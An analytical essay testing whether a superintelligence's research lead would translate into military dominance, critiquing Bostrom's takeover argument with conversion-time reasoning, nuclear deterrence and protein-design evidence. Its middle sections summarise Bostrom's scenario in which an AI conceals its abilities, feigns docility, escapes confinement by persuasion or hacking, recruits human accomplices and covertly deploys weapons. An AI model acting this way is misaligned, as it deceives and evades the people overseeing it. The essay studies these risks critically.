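# From a lead in technology research to military dominance: what superintelligence writing assumes

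## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually imagined as a machine, that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Since the 1960s, writers have argued that such a machine would enormously speed up invention, and some concluded that whoever had the first one could overpower everyone else. The best-known version of that conclusion is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that a machine far better than all of humanity at technology research, and at a handful of other strategic skills, could overcome any opposition, including armed forces.

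Knowing how to make a weapon is different from having it. Suppose a laboratory knows how to build a weapon that would defeat every army on earth, but has not built one. A dozen police officers could still shut the laboratory down. To turn the plans into power, its staff have to find out whether the weapon works, make enough of them, and supply them to people or machines able to use them, all before a rival copies the weapon, finds a counter to it or bombs the factory. The resulting force also has to beat existing armies and navies, some of which have nuclear weapons. How long would all this take, and how much of that time could a superintelligence save?

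### Superintelligence and takeoff

Bostrom (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The definition covers only thinking and does not mention output or force. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) uses a more demanding definition. It requires that a machine superintelligence also be "capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances" much faster than people are used to. A machine whose brilliant ideas took forty years to become products would not meet that requirement. The 2014 definition is better for judging the laboratory's case because it leaves open the link between thought and physical results.

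That link needs an argument. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He was reviewing the Bostrom book that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, a post from the online reading group that Katja Grace ran in 2014. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains but mice get along fine. His example refutes nothing, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who infers much greater power from much greater intelligence.

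Takeoff is the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman machine intelligence. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last (pp. 62–63), and *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). These categories describe how quickly a machine gets better at thinking. After a two-day takeoff, a laboratory could have superb plans but only the equipment it started with.

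The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good and added that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge expected progress to speed up because minds can run "what if's" in the head, while evolution has to try everything out in the world. He also thought economic and military competition would defeat any ban. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, added an account of how an AI could gain physical power. He wrote that it would first want "rapid infrastructure",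 a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. In a scenario he admitted was strictly imagined, the AI got this in about a week through molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with tiny machines. Bostrom's 2014 book combined these arguments and named the outcome.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (p. 78). Because the term is defined by its result, the sentence "a project with a decisive strategic advantage could take over the world" is true by definition, just as a fatal dose is by definition one that kills. Calling a laboratory's lead decisive therefore assumes that its staff could test a weapon, build it in quantity, get it into position and win. To make a claim that could turn out false,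 a writer has to start from something measurable, such as an eighteen-month lead in AI research, and then show that a lead of that size is enough.

Whether a technology is good enough to dominate the world also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A machine could wreck civilization, killing everyone, and be destroyed along with it, without ever having had a decisive strategic advantage. Doubting that a machine could conquer the world therefore doesn't necessarily mean doubting that it could cause a catastrophe.

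In an exchange under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Joshua Fox suggested that the United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage just after the Second World War. It could have attacked Soviet cities with the few atomic bombs it had in the first year, then built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another participant doubted that the bombers would have got through Soviet air defences. Even if they had, he or she argued, losing a few more cities would not have crippled a country that had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. Neither claim can be tested, but both participants took for granted that the Americans knew how to make the bomb. They disagreed over whether destroying a few cities would have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union.

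A decisive strategic advantage might lead to a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly machine. A singleton could arise through conquest, but Bostrom also allows for one that grows out of shared values or a self-enforcing moral code. A singleton could therefore form without anyone having held a decisive strategic advantage, and a state with that advantage could decline to use it.

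### The four stages of conversion

Conversion is the design, testing, production and deployment that turn a research lead into usable force. Each step uses different resources, so great skill at one need not carry over to the next.

Design is the stage closest to pure thought, and the one where a superintelligence would help most directly. It mainly requires computing and existing measurements of the world. For testing, engineers need prototypes, instruments, a place to run experiments, and enough time for physical processes to happen. To confirm that an engine can run for five hundred hours, they have to run it for about that long unless they have found a shortcut they can trust. The plain case implicitly skips this stage. A laboratory that has never built its weapon may have an excellent design, but its staff may not know whether the weapon would defeat every army.

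Producing weapons takes materials, energy, machine tools and factories, and the total cost grows with the number of weapons. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that somehow becomes a thousand times more productive. He estimated that it would then match a trillion-dollar enterprise but still be smaller than the world's militaries. He added that war "also requires big capital investments in personnel and equipment", so AI seemed to him, at first sight, better suited to productive work than to fighting.

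Finished weapons are no use for defense if they are on the wrong continent. Deploying them requires transport, fuel, spare parts, communications and trained users. Weapons that steer themselves don't need a pilot, but they still need people or machines to move, charge and repair them.

If the stages run one after another, the conversion time, counted from the start of design until enough working weapons are in place, is a plain sum:

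conversion time = design + testing + production + deployment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon needs two years of design, two of testing, three of production and one of deployment. A machine that cut design to an afternoon would reduce the total from eight years to about six. That would be useful but would hardly revolutionize warfare. To get the total down to weeks, the machine would have to shorten every stage. Real programmes overlap their stages, which saves time, and repeat stages when a test fails, which adds time, but the total still can't be shorter than the slowest physical stage.

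Conversion has to finish within the usable lead, which is the time before a rival can copy, counter or sabotage the new weapon. A lead need not shrink at a steady rate, however. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose members expect AI systems to take over AI research itself. Progress would then compound, and whoever crossed that threshold first would pull further ahead every month. If so, rivals might never catch up by copying, but they could still resort to sabotage, which takes much less skill than invention.

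The same authors list the military gains that this school expects. Alongside drone swarms and novel weapons of mass destruction, they include a way of making weapons, the automation of key industries leading to "an explosion in production capacity". Its inclusion suggests that at least some believers in dominance see that designs are not enough, and it makes their case depend largely on how fast anyone could build the automated factories.

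### Deterrence and the forces that already exist

Even if conversion is finished before the lead runs out, the new weapon still has to defeat the opponent's fielded forces, meaning the weapons and units that have crews and supplies and can fight now. Nuclear forces are the hardest to defeat, because an attacker who destroys nearly all of them can still lose its cities to the rest.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat works only if the weapons needed to carry it out would survive the attack. A second strike is retaliation by nuclear forces that have survived an attack. A disarming strike aims to prevent that retaliation by destroying an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used, or by disabling them by cutting the links that carry the order to fire. A government that trusts its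 second strike can wait when it receives a warning, while one that fears a disarming strike has a reason to fire early, before it loses its weapons.

Nuclear states that can afford it keep several kinds of launcher, so that a single technical advance is unlikely to threaten all of them. Silos sit at known positions under thick concrete, so an attacker needs many accurate warheads to destroy them. Mobile launchers on trucks survive by moving, so the attacker has to know where each one is at the moment of the strike. Submarines hide under the ocean, where radar and cameras are nearly useless. Russia and China have all three, while the United States has silos, submarines and bombers. A breakthrough in missile accuracy would threaten the silos but not the submarines, and better underwater detection would not help an attacker find the trucks.

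A simple calculation shows how difficult a disarming strike is. Suppose that ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, the chance that at least one survives is about one in ten.

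This reasoning is weak because it assumes that each submarine's survival is independent of the others'. If someone found a way to make the whole ocean transparent, the submarines' fates would be linked, and multiplying their individual probabilities would no longer be valid. Mixing launcher types protects against such a discovery, since a single one is unlikely to expose silos, trucks and submarines at once. It is reasonable to ask whether a superintelligence could make several such discoveries close together, and some recent writers claim that it could undo nuclear deterrence.

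Deterrence also matters long before the final battle. Turning a research lead into weapons takes months or years, and existing arsenals are ready throughout that time. A nuclear state that learned what the laboratory was building could threaten it, or strike the factory, before the first weapon was produced.

### Who holds the lead

The laboratory's owner, who holds the lead, could be a state that controls an AI or an AI acting for itself, and arguments that work for one can fail for the other.

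Leopold Aschenbrenner writes about states using superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecasts that it will give "a decisive military advantage" and warns that authoritarian governments could use it for world conquest. Amadori and colleagues place him in the dominance school, whose members assume that a superintelligence's operators will be able to control it. Those who reject that assumption belong to what the paper calls the extinction doctrine. They largely agree with the dominance school about the pace and extent of AI progress, but expect a superintelligence to escape human control and pursue its own goals. Bostrom's takeover scenario fits the extinction doctrine. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, the machine improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and only then acts openly.

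A state starts with much of the conversion already done. It has factories, ports, soldiers, the legal power to redirect an economy, and perhaps nuclear weapons. But its cities are exposed to retaliation, and satellites can detect new factories as it builds them. An AI acting for itself has to buy, steal or persuade people to provide everything physical it needs, which should make production and deployment much harder. However, its opponents may not know that a contest has begun. They also have fewer targets for retaliation, although they could still attack the data centres and power supply it depends on.

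An AI may also differ from a government in its attitude to risk. One participant in Grace's reading group remarked that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of global supremacy or destruction, whereas an AI without risk aversion might take it. Deterrence assumes an opponent who minds losing, which is usually a reasonable assumption about governments but much less certain for a machine whose goals nobody chose with care.

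In practice the holders could be hard to tell apart. Some years later in the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy and somehow in charge at the end. Such an AI would use a state's factories and soldiers, so most of the objections about production would no longer apply to it. A private company is in a weaker position than either a state or such an AI. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. A laboratory that has neither a government's support nor the means to hide from one has to worry first about its own country's army.

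## What Bostrom's argument says

Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* is mostly about an AI acting for itself. Bostrom supposes that a digital superintelligence exists and wants to take control of the world (p. 91). He thinks it probably could, even though it would start out as software, with no factories or soldiers. He also says that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage (p. 95).

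### Why intelligence should bring power

Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to brains with "a slightly expanded set of faculties" compared with those of other animals (p. 91). Better brains let people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology accumulated over generations until they made space flight, hydrogen bombs and factory farms possible. He reasons that if a slight difference had such large effects, anything much more intelligent than people could be extremely powerful. It could invent technologies much faster and plan better.

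Bostrom (2009) had already expressed this view in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, where he called human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. If he was right, adding brain power would speed up development until some other limit took over, such as the supply of steel or the number of test ranges. We can't tell from the history of human brains how far away that next limit is.

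That history also includes a very long delay. Bostrom mentions the people of twenty thousand years ago, who had stone axes, bone tools and fire (p. 104). Their brains were probably much like ours, yet they were nowhere near building a hydrogen bomb. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant wrote that their capabilities were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet, and that intelligence alone "does not bring extreme power". Another replied that Stone Age people had still spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

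Better brains gave people an early advantage, but they could build modern weapons only after thousands of years of using tools to make better tools. A superintelligence could skip most of that process because it would inherit existing libraries and machine tools. But it would still have to build any equipment a new weapon required that didn't yet exist.

### Six superpowers, none of them manufacturing

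Bostrom describes a superintelligence by listing six strategically important tasks rather than by giving it a single score. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could actually do (p. 93). He says that a system that "sufficiently excels" at one of the six tasks has the corresponding superpower, and that a full superintelligence would have all six. His list (p. 94), shortened, is as follows.

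| Superpower | Skills involved | Strategic relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving thought | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals, overcoming intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuading them | Recruiting helpers, talking its way out of confinement, influencing states |
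| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking over computers, stealing money, hijacking infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technologies, finding development paths | Military force, surveillance, space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Productive intellectual work of various kinds | Wealth to buy influence, services and hardware |

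The full entry for military force in Bostrom's table is "Creation of powerful military force". It is in the last column, as a use for skill at technology research. The skills listed next to it are designing, modelling, and working out which things to develop in what order, all of which an engineer could do at a desk. No row covers production, logistics or combat.

Bostrom's chapter "Cognitive superpowers" reasonably focuses on cognitive abilities, but the last column of its table includes a physical result, which he lists as if it came with the design skills. His own book indicates how much work lies between a design and a physical result. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and he notes that the vast majority were construction workers or building operators (p. 84).

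Some of the other superpowers would help to fill the gap. An AI that was good enough at hacking could take over military robots that somebody else had built. It could also use economic productivity to earn money for hardware, and social manipulation to recruit human helpers. These are real routes to force, and possibly quicker ones than research, because the factories and weapons already exist. But an AI that relied on them would have only the weapons people already had and whatever existing suppliers could make for it, so it would still need another source for the overwhelming new weapon.

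Bostrom sees part of this difficulty. He imagines an engineering AI that can invent molecular machines or futuristic weapons from a rough description but has no other skills. He doubts that such an AI could have the technology research superpower (p. 95), because it might need other abilities to understand what its users wanted, predict how a design would behave in the real world, cope with unexpected malfunctions, and obtain materials.

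That is a fair description of much of testing and production. However, Bostrom raises it while discussing whether a *narrow* AI could have the superpower, and he treats every item as requiring wider "intellectual faculties". A superintelligence has those by definition, so his reservation doesn't apply to it. But a superintelligence would still have to wait for parts to arrive and for prototypes to run long enough to fail.

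### Better than everyone else combined

Bostrom explains at the end of the chapter that whether an agent "sufficiently excel[s]" depends on how it compares with others (p. 104). For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, he compares the agent with the people it is up against, such as rival strategists or computer security experts. His test is stricter for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, where an agent has the superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

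It follows, he says, that at most one agent can hold a particular superpower at a time. For technology research this is easy to check. Let *a* and *b* be the research abilities of two agents, and let *r* be the combined ability of everybody else. The superpower belongs to the first agent only if

a > b + r

and to the second only if

b > a + r

If both held, adding them would give a + b > a + b + 2r, which is impossible because r can't be negative. So if two equally capable machines appeared in rival countries, neither would have the superpower, even if each could invent more than all of humanity.

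This is why Bostrom cares about takeoff speed. In a fast or moderate takeoff, he thinks, one project will probably get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow one, several projects could advance together, and perhaps none would ever exceed all the others combined. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead at all. He argues that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules, so "there's no one place to improve it" (quoted in Brundage 2015). Brundage's largely admiring review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, concludes that the book "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid takeover by one machine.

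Even if Hanson is wrong and one machine does out-research the world, Bostrom's test compares the machine's research ability with everyone else's, not its weapons with theirs. Research ability is a rate, like income, while an arsenal is a stock that states have built up over decades, like savings. A person who starts earning more than the rest of the town combined is not yet richer than the town. How soon the machine's lead in research becomes a lead in weapons depends on how large existing arsenals are and how quickly the machine can turn research into weapons.

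A machine could therefore pass Bostrom's test without owning any weapons. It would have a reason to expect military superiority later, provided that nobody stopped it first and that it could get its inventions built. The relative definition makes conversion time more important, because a rate of invention has to be converted into a stock of weapons.

### The takeover scenario

Bostrom describes the takeover in four phases (pp. 95–97). In the first, the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence. At first, the programmers do most of the work of improving it. Once the AI becomes better at AI design than they are, the recursive self-improvement phase starts. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and the AI uses its growing skill to acquire all the other superpowers. By the end of this phase it is strongly superintelligent, but in the story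 it has not yet built anything outside a computer.

The AI first acts on the physical world in the covert preparation phase. It works out a robust plan, hides how capable it has become, and may pretend to be docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades someone to connect it or hacks its way out. It can then spread over the internet and raise money, legally or illegally. Bostrom writes that it could get physical work done by taking control of robots and automated laboratories, talking people into serving as its "legs and hands", or paying for services.

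In the overt implementation phase, the AI is strong enough to stop acting in secret. The phase may begin with a strike that eliminates humanity and any automatic systems that could intelligently oppose the AI. Bostrom suggests the AI could do this by activating an advanced weapon that it has "perfected using its technology research superpower and covertly deployed" during the previous phase (p. 97).

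To perfect a weapon, the AI has to design it and find out whether it works, and in that sentence Bostrom attributes both to the AI's research superpower. The weapons are then "deployed", which requires enough of them to exist and be in position, but he doesn't mention anyone making them. His next sentence offers a way around this problem, because a weapon that copies itself might need only a microscopic initial stock. But that sentence begins with "If", and he offers nothing comparable for a weapon that somebody would have to manufacture.

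The order of events in Bostrom's scenario makes the decisive weapon harder to produce. The AI builds its own infrastructure of physical manipulators in the final, overt phase (p. 99). It doesn't have this yet at the time of the strike, so it must have made the weapon in secret, using borrowed laboratories, hired firms or unwitting helpers.

Bostrom also mentions takeovers that need no new weapon. The AI could hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets, bias the flow of information, or hack into existing weapons. He thinks these methods might be "unnecessarily slow" compared with building at molecular or atomic speed (p. 97). That comparison is fair only if the molecular machinery already exists. If the AI must first invent it, test it and get it made, hijacking a ready-to-fire missile force could well be quicker.

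In another version, the AI is so sure of its invincibility that it doesn't attack. It covers the earth with solar panels, reactors and supercomputers, perhaps within days or weeks, and people die because they have nowhere left to live. This version involves no military contest, because Bostrom assumes from the start that nobody could interfere.

Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on these details, which are "in any case unknowable and intended for illustration only" (p. 97). He says a concrete scenario establishes at best a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goal, because it could probably think of a better plan than any person can (p. 99).

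The reasoning is sound if the scenario would work. If a competent human plan would take two years, a superintelligence needs two years at most, because it could follow the human plan. But a scenario with a missing stage might not work at all, and then it sets no upper limit on the time needed. Bostrom stipulates that the AI won't adopt a plan so stupid that even present-day humans can foresee its failure (p. 96). This doesn't help much, because it rules out bad plans without showing that a good one exists. Even a perfect chess player with a lone king will lose to a competent player who has a king and a queen.

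### "Its brain, not its hands"

Bostrom makes his strongest claim about physical means in a box about one scenario, in which an AI orders DNA by post and has someone mix the resulting proteins into a primitive molecular machine. He lists developments that might help an AI take control, including military drones, automated factories and laboratories, and electronic payments, but doubts that any of them would make a difference in the end. He writes that a "superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands" (p. 99). It will need an actuator, a means of acting on the world, at some point, but one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the covert preparation.

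This argument has considerable merit. Presidents and generals do little physical work themselves, and physical strength doesn't explain why some are much more powerful than others. A superintelligence that was good at persuading people could get many of them to work for it. And if two projects had the same equipment, the more intelligent one should win.

But presidents and generals give orders to organizations that already exist and whose members have reasons to obey. An AI with one accomplice has to create such an organization. Suppose its plan required as much labour as the Manhattan Project. One person would need 130,000 years to match the hours the project's staff worked in a single year at its peak. Even if better planning by the AI cut that labour to a thousandth, its accomplice would need 130 years.

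A superintelligence would instead use its accomplice to set up a company, earn money, hire staff and buy machines. All of that is possible, but it takes time, and any supplier or employee might notice something odd. By then many people would be working for the AI, and its progress would depend partly on how fast they work.

Bostrom's AI needs only one human accomplice if what that person assembles can go on to build everything else. The molecular machine in the box is supposed to do this by building better machines, which then build better ones again. The claim about brains and hands therefore depends on a technology that is small, capable and easy to start. Without one, an AI might still win because of its intelligence, but how soon it won would depend on its physical capabilities.

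### A threshold for a world without opponents

Later in the chapter, Bostrom argues that an agent needs surprisingly little to gain enormous power in the long run. He defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" (p. 100). A set of capabilities exceeds it if a patient system, alert to the risk of its own extinction, could use them to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, "if it faced no intelligent opposition or competition".

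Bostrom argues that one capability can lead to the next. An agent with a molecular assembler could develop whatever other technologies it needed, including von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves using material they find. It would need to launch only one to start colonizing space. Bostrom concludes that the threshold "appears to be quite low" (p. 103). Limited forms of superintelligence would exceed it if they had a way to start this process. Today, an ordinary screen that an accomplice could read would be enough.

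Bostrom says that present-day humanity exceeds the threshold, or would if it were unified and wise, and that one could even argue that our Stone Age ancestors did (p. 104). On that argument, they had enough technology to have an excellent chance of surviving until now, and everything else would follow with time.

This claim is about long-run survival. It can't be used to show that a superintelligence would win a war, because the threshold is defined for an agent with no opponents. A Stone Age tribe with spear-throwers may be above the threshold, but it would lose to a platoon of modern infantry. If a capability set that weak exceeds the threshold, then exceeding it doesn't show how an agent would do against an armed opponent.

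Bostrom's wise singleton is also patient. It "could afford to go slow" (p. 103), perfecting its schools and its methods of making decisions before it tried anything dangerous. A factory that took thirty years to build would hardly matter to an agent planning for trillions of years, but the delay would matter a great deal to an AI with a usable lead of eighteen months. An enemy, unlike nature, can also adapt to what the agent is doing, for example by bombing the factory.

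Bostrom draws this distinction himself, saying that an agent's ability to shape the future depends on how its capabilities compare with those of agents who have conflicting goals (p. 99). He repeats the point just before giving the relative definition of a superpower (p. 104). The low threshold supports the claim that a superintelligence could do almost anything once it had won, but someone reading the chapter quickly could easily mistake it for support for the takeover scenario.

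### The argument in numbered steps

Here is the argument for conquest by means of a new weapon, with the missing steps put in.

1. People dominate other animals mainly because they are more intelligent. (Argued for, from human history, p. 91.)
2. An agent far more intelligent than people could therefore invent technology much faster than they can, and plan better. (Argued for, from the human example and the advantages of digital hardware.)
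3. An agent has the technology research superpower if its research ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. (Definition, p. 104.)
4. If takeoff is fast or moderate, a single superintelligence will probably come to hold that superpower and the other five. (Argued for, mostly in the chapters before this one.)
5. An agent with the technology research superpower can turn a design into a weapon that works. (Assumed.)
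6. It can make enough of these weapons and put them in place before anyone copies, counters or sabotages them. (Assumed, though Bostrom gives a reason for the special case of weapons that copy themselves.)
7. The weapons will defeat all the forces that already exist, nuclear forces included. (Assumed.)
8. An agent with advantages sufficient for complete world domination has a decisive strategic advantage. (Definition, p. 78.)
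9. The first superintelligence would therefore probably have a decisive strategic advantage. (Conclusion, p. 95.)

Bostrom doesn't state the assumptions about testing, production and combat, but his argument depends on them, or something like them, to get from better research to world domination through a new weapon. If the AI hijacks existing weapons instead, the argument no longer depends on the assumptions about testing and production, but the AI still has to defeat any forces it failed to hijack.

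Other readers have compressed the argument further. The anonymous outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reduces chapter 6 to one premise, that a seed superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring all the earth's resources under its control. Bostrom argues at length for the cognitive means but rather briefly for the physical ones. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* has a premise that goes directly from the development of superintelligence to a decisive strategic advantage.

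Both summaries are fair, because Bostrom also tends to go straight from a lead in superintelligence to a decisive strategic advantage. In chapter 5, he describes a project that attains strong superintelligence three months before its nearest rival reaches the stage of explosive self-improvement. He says that this "would give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage" (pp. 82–83), without asking what the project could build in three months. When he sums up chapter 6, he says that a superintelligence *with* a decisive strategic advantage could form a stable singleton (p. 104), which takes the advantage for granted.

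Bostrom would probably reply that nobody needs to know the details. He writes that even without knowing what means a superintelligence would use, we can conclude that it would likely rearrange the earth's resources to suit its goals, at least if it had no intellectual peers and people had not taken effective safety measures in advance (p. 99). In the same way, a chess player can predict losing to a grandmaster without knowing how the grandmaster will win. This is a serious argument, and the assumptions about testing, production and combat depend on it. It works only if greater intelligence reliably leads to greater power, whatever the circumstances.

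### Davis's objection and the best reply

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014) agreed that a small increase in brain size and complexity preceded humanity's spectacular rise. But he pointed out that the much larger increase before it, over the whole evolution of animals up to the first humans, had no such effect. He therefore saw no reason to assume that the next increase would bring great power. This is the background to his question about elephants and mice.

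He also accused Bostrom of treating large intelligence as "virtual omnipotence". In the book's scenarios, he wrote, the machine easily outsmarts eight billion people working together to avoid being enslaved or exterminated. He was also unimpressed by the idea that a faster machine is more powerful, because, he argued, if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can if its users wait ten times as long.

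Part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because Davis says in the same review that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence across animals, since there is no useful measure of animal intelligence. If so, elephants show only that brains can grow without a gain in power, not that intelligence can. Perhaps elephants are only slightly more intelligent than mice, or are intelligent in ways that don't help much without hands and language. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, takes the elephant's brain as a sign that a wall of complexity may keep both people and machines from becoming much more intelligent. If he is right, superintelligence may never appear, in which case there is no need to ask how much power it would have.

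The best reply came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Davis on AI capability and motivation* denies that Bostrom's argument requires an omnipotent AI. People have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited in many ways, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over people.

It also argues that the gap between elephants and mice is the wrong comparison, because digital hardware allows for much larger gaps. Bostrom estimates that a speedup of at least a million times over the human brain is physically possible. A group of AI scientists who were no better than human ones, but a million times faster, could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Saving time is the main aim in a race to develop a weapon, so speed would matter there even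 if, as Davis had said, it only saves time.

I think this answers the elephant example well and makes the claim about invention considerably more plausible, but it is less convincing on the step from invention to power. MIRI imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge *and technologies* they wanted, and suggests that this person could conceivably become dominant in wealth and power. That may be right, but a traveller who arrives in the eleventh century with a shipload of rifles is in a very different position from one who arrives with a drawing of a rifle. The second would have to find decent steel, build a lathe and make gunpowder that burned evenly, all without being robbed or killed. An AI that has just had 2,700 years of ideas in a day is more like the traveller with the drawing, although it has much better workshops to choose from.

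MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a scientific breakthrough required a massive particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it might limit the AI's progress more than its speed of thought. People could then monitor and regulate the AI more easily. MIRI adds that nobody should count on such obstacles, which is sensible advice when deciding how careful to be. But anyone who claims that the AI would win has to show that there won't be such obstacles, or that the AI could get past them before anyone noticed what it was building.

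## Design and testing: how much can thought replace experiment?

Takeover scenarios tend to assume that a superintelligence could foresee almost everything about how a design would perform. It would need little more than one prototype before starting production, so testing would add days to the conversion time instead of years. On that assumption, the 2,700 years of thought that MIRI's AI scientists could fit into a day would be nearly as useful as 2,700 years in a workshop. If the AI needed much more testing, it would spend most of those years waiting for results.

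### The mail-order scenario

Yudkowsky gave the best-known example of such a shortcut in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and Bostrom repeats it in Box 6 of *Superintelligence* (p. 98). Yudkowsky was answering the objection that a fast mind still has to wait for slow human hands. He replied that no law of nature makes physical work slow. Molecules interact in trillionths of a second or less, and the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations a second. Yudkowsky expected a fast AI to put all its ingenuity into finding faster ways to act on the world, just as people would try to build faster arms if they could touch the outside world only through very slow mechanical ones.

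His route to faster arms has five steps, given here in outline.

| Step | Kind of work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to design proteins that do a chosen job | Calculation | Errors stay hidden until someone makes the proteins |
| Order the molecules from commercial laboratories | Physical | Delays, faulty products, a refused order |
| Find a person to receive and combine them | Persuasion, then physical | The helper makes a mistake or backs out |
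| The molecules form a crude machine that accepts instructions | Physical | Nothing forms, or the machine doesn't respond |
| The crude machine builds better ones, which build better ones again | Calculation and physical work in turn | Any generation could fail |

Bostrom says the AI needs its technology research superpower only to design the proteins and to get from the crude machine to advanced ones. He says the remaining steps require no more than human intelligence.

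Yudkowsky's estimate of about a week starts from the moment the AI can solve the protein folding problem. At a millionfold speedup, a week is 19,500 years of thinking time. He added that a smarter mind might find a better route.

Some laboratories at the time boasted of delivering in 72 hours, so a week has room for two consecutive orders. The estimate therefore assumes that almost everything works at the first or second attempt. If the crude machine instead took thirty attempts at a week each, the AI would need about seven months. That is still extremely fast for a new technology, so a moderate number of failures doesn't rule out the scenario.

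It faces a bigger problem if the attempts run into the thousands, or if the AI can't tell why one failed. When nothing happens in a beaker, it looks much the same whatever went wrong. Finding the cause takes instruments, samples and the skill to use them, and a gullible helper with a beaker has none of these. The last row of the table also covers much more than the others. It includes the whole development of molecular manufacturing, with an unknown number of generations, and Yudkowsky gives it one sentence.

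### Better proteins, but no molecular factory

Part of the scenario has since come true. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes, which largely determine what the proteins can do. Predicting the shape from the chain was an unsolved problem in 2008. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million structures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates in a footnote that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of AlphaFold's output. It also cautions that AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does, and that experiments give finer detail about properties that matter for drugs.

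Protein design has improved as well. A common task is to make a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in cancer. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that success rates with earlier methods were generally below 1 per cent, and below 0.01 per cent for some targets. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* cites rates of 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target, reported by the developers of BindCraft, a design program built on AlphaFold.

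Another program, *BoltzGen*, was tested on nine targets chosen to be hard, each unlike any protein whose structure was known with something bound to it. Laboratories tested 15 or fewer designs against each target and found strong binders for six of the nine, meaning binders that hold on even at concentrations of around a billionth of a mole per litre. The success rate was the same with two different kinds of protein. Short chains called peptides did less well against the protein RagC. Of the 29 tested, 7 bound, and the best of them bound far more weakly.

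The 66 per cent is the share of targets for which at least one design worked, not the share of designs that worked. If every target had been equally hard and had received 15 designs, a success rate of only 7 per cent per design would have produced at least one binder for two-thirds of the targets. A 7 per cent rate is far better than one in ten thousand, and very useful to a drug company, which can discard the failures. In the mail-order scenario, though, many different proteins have to work together. If a machine needed twenty new parts and each design had an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all twenty worked first time would be about one in a million.

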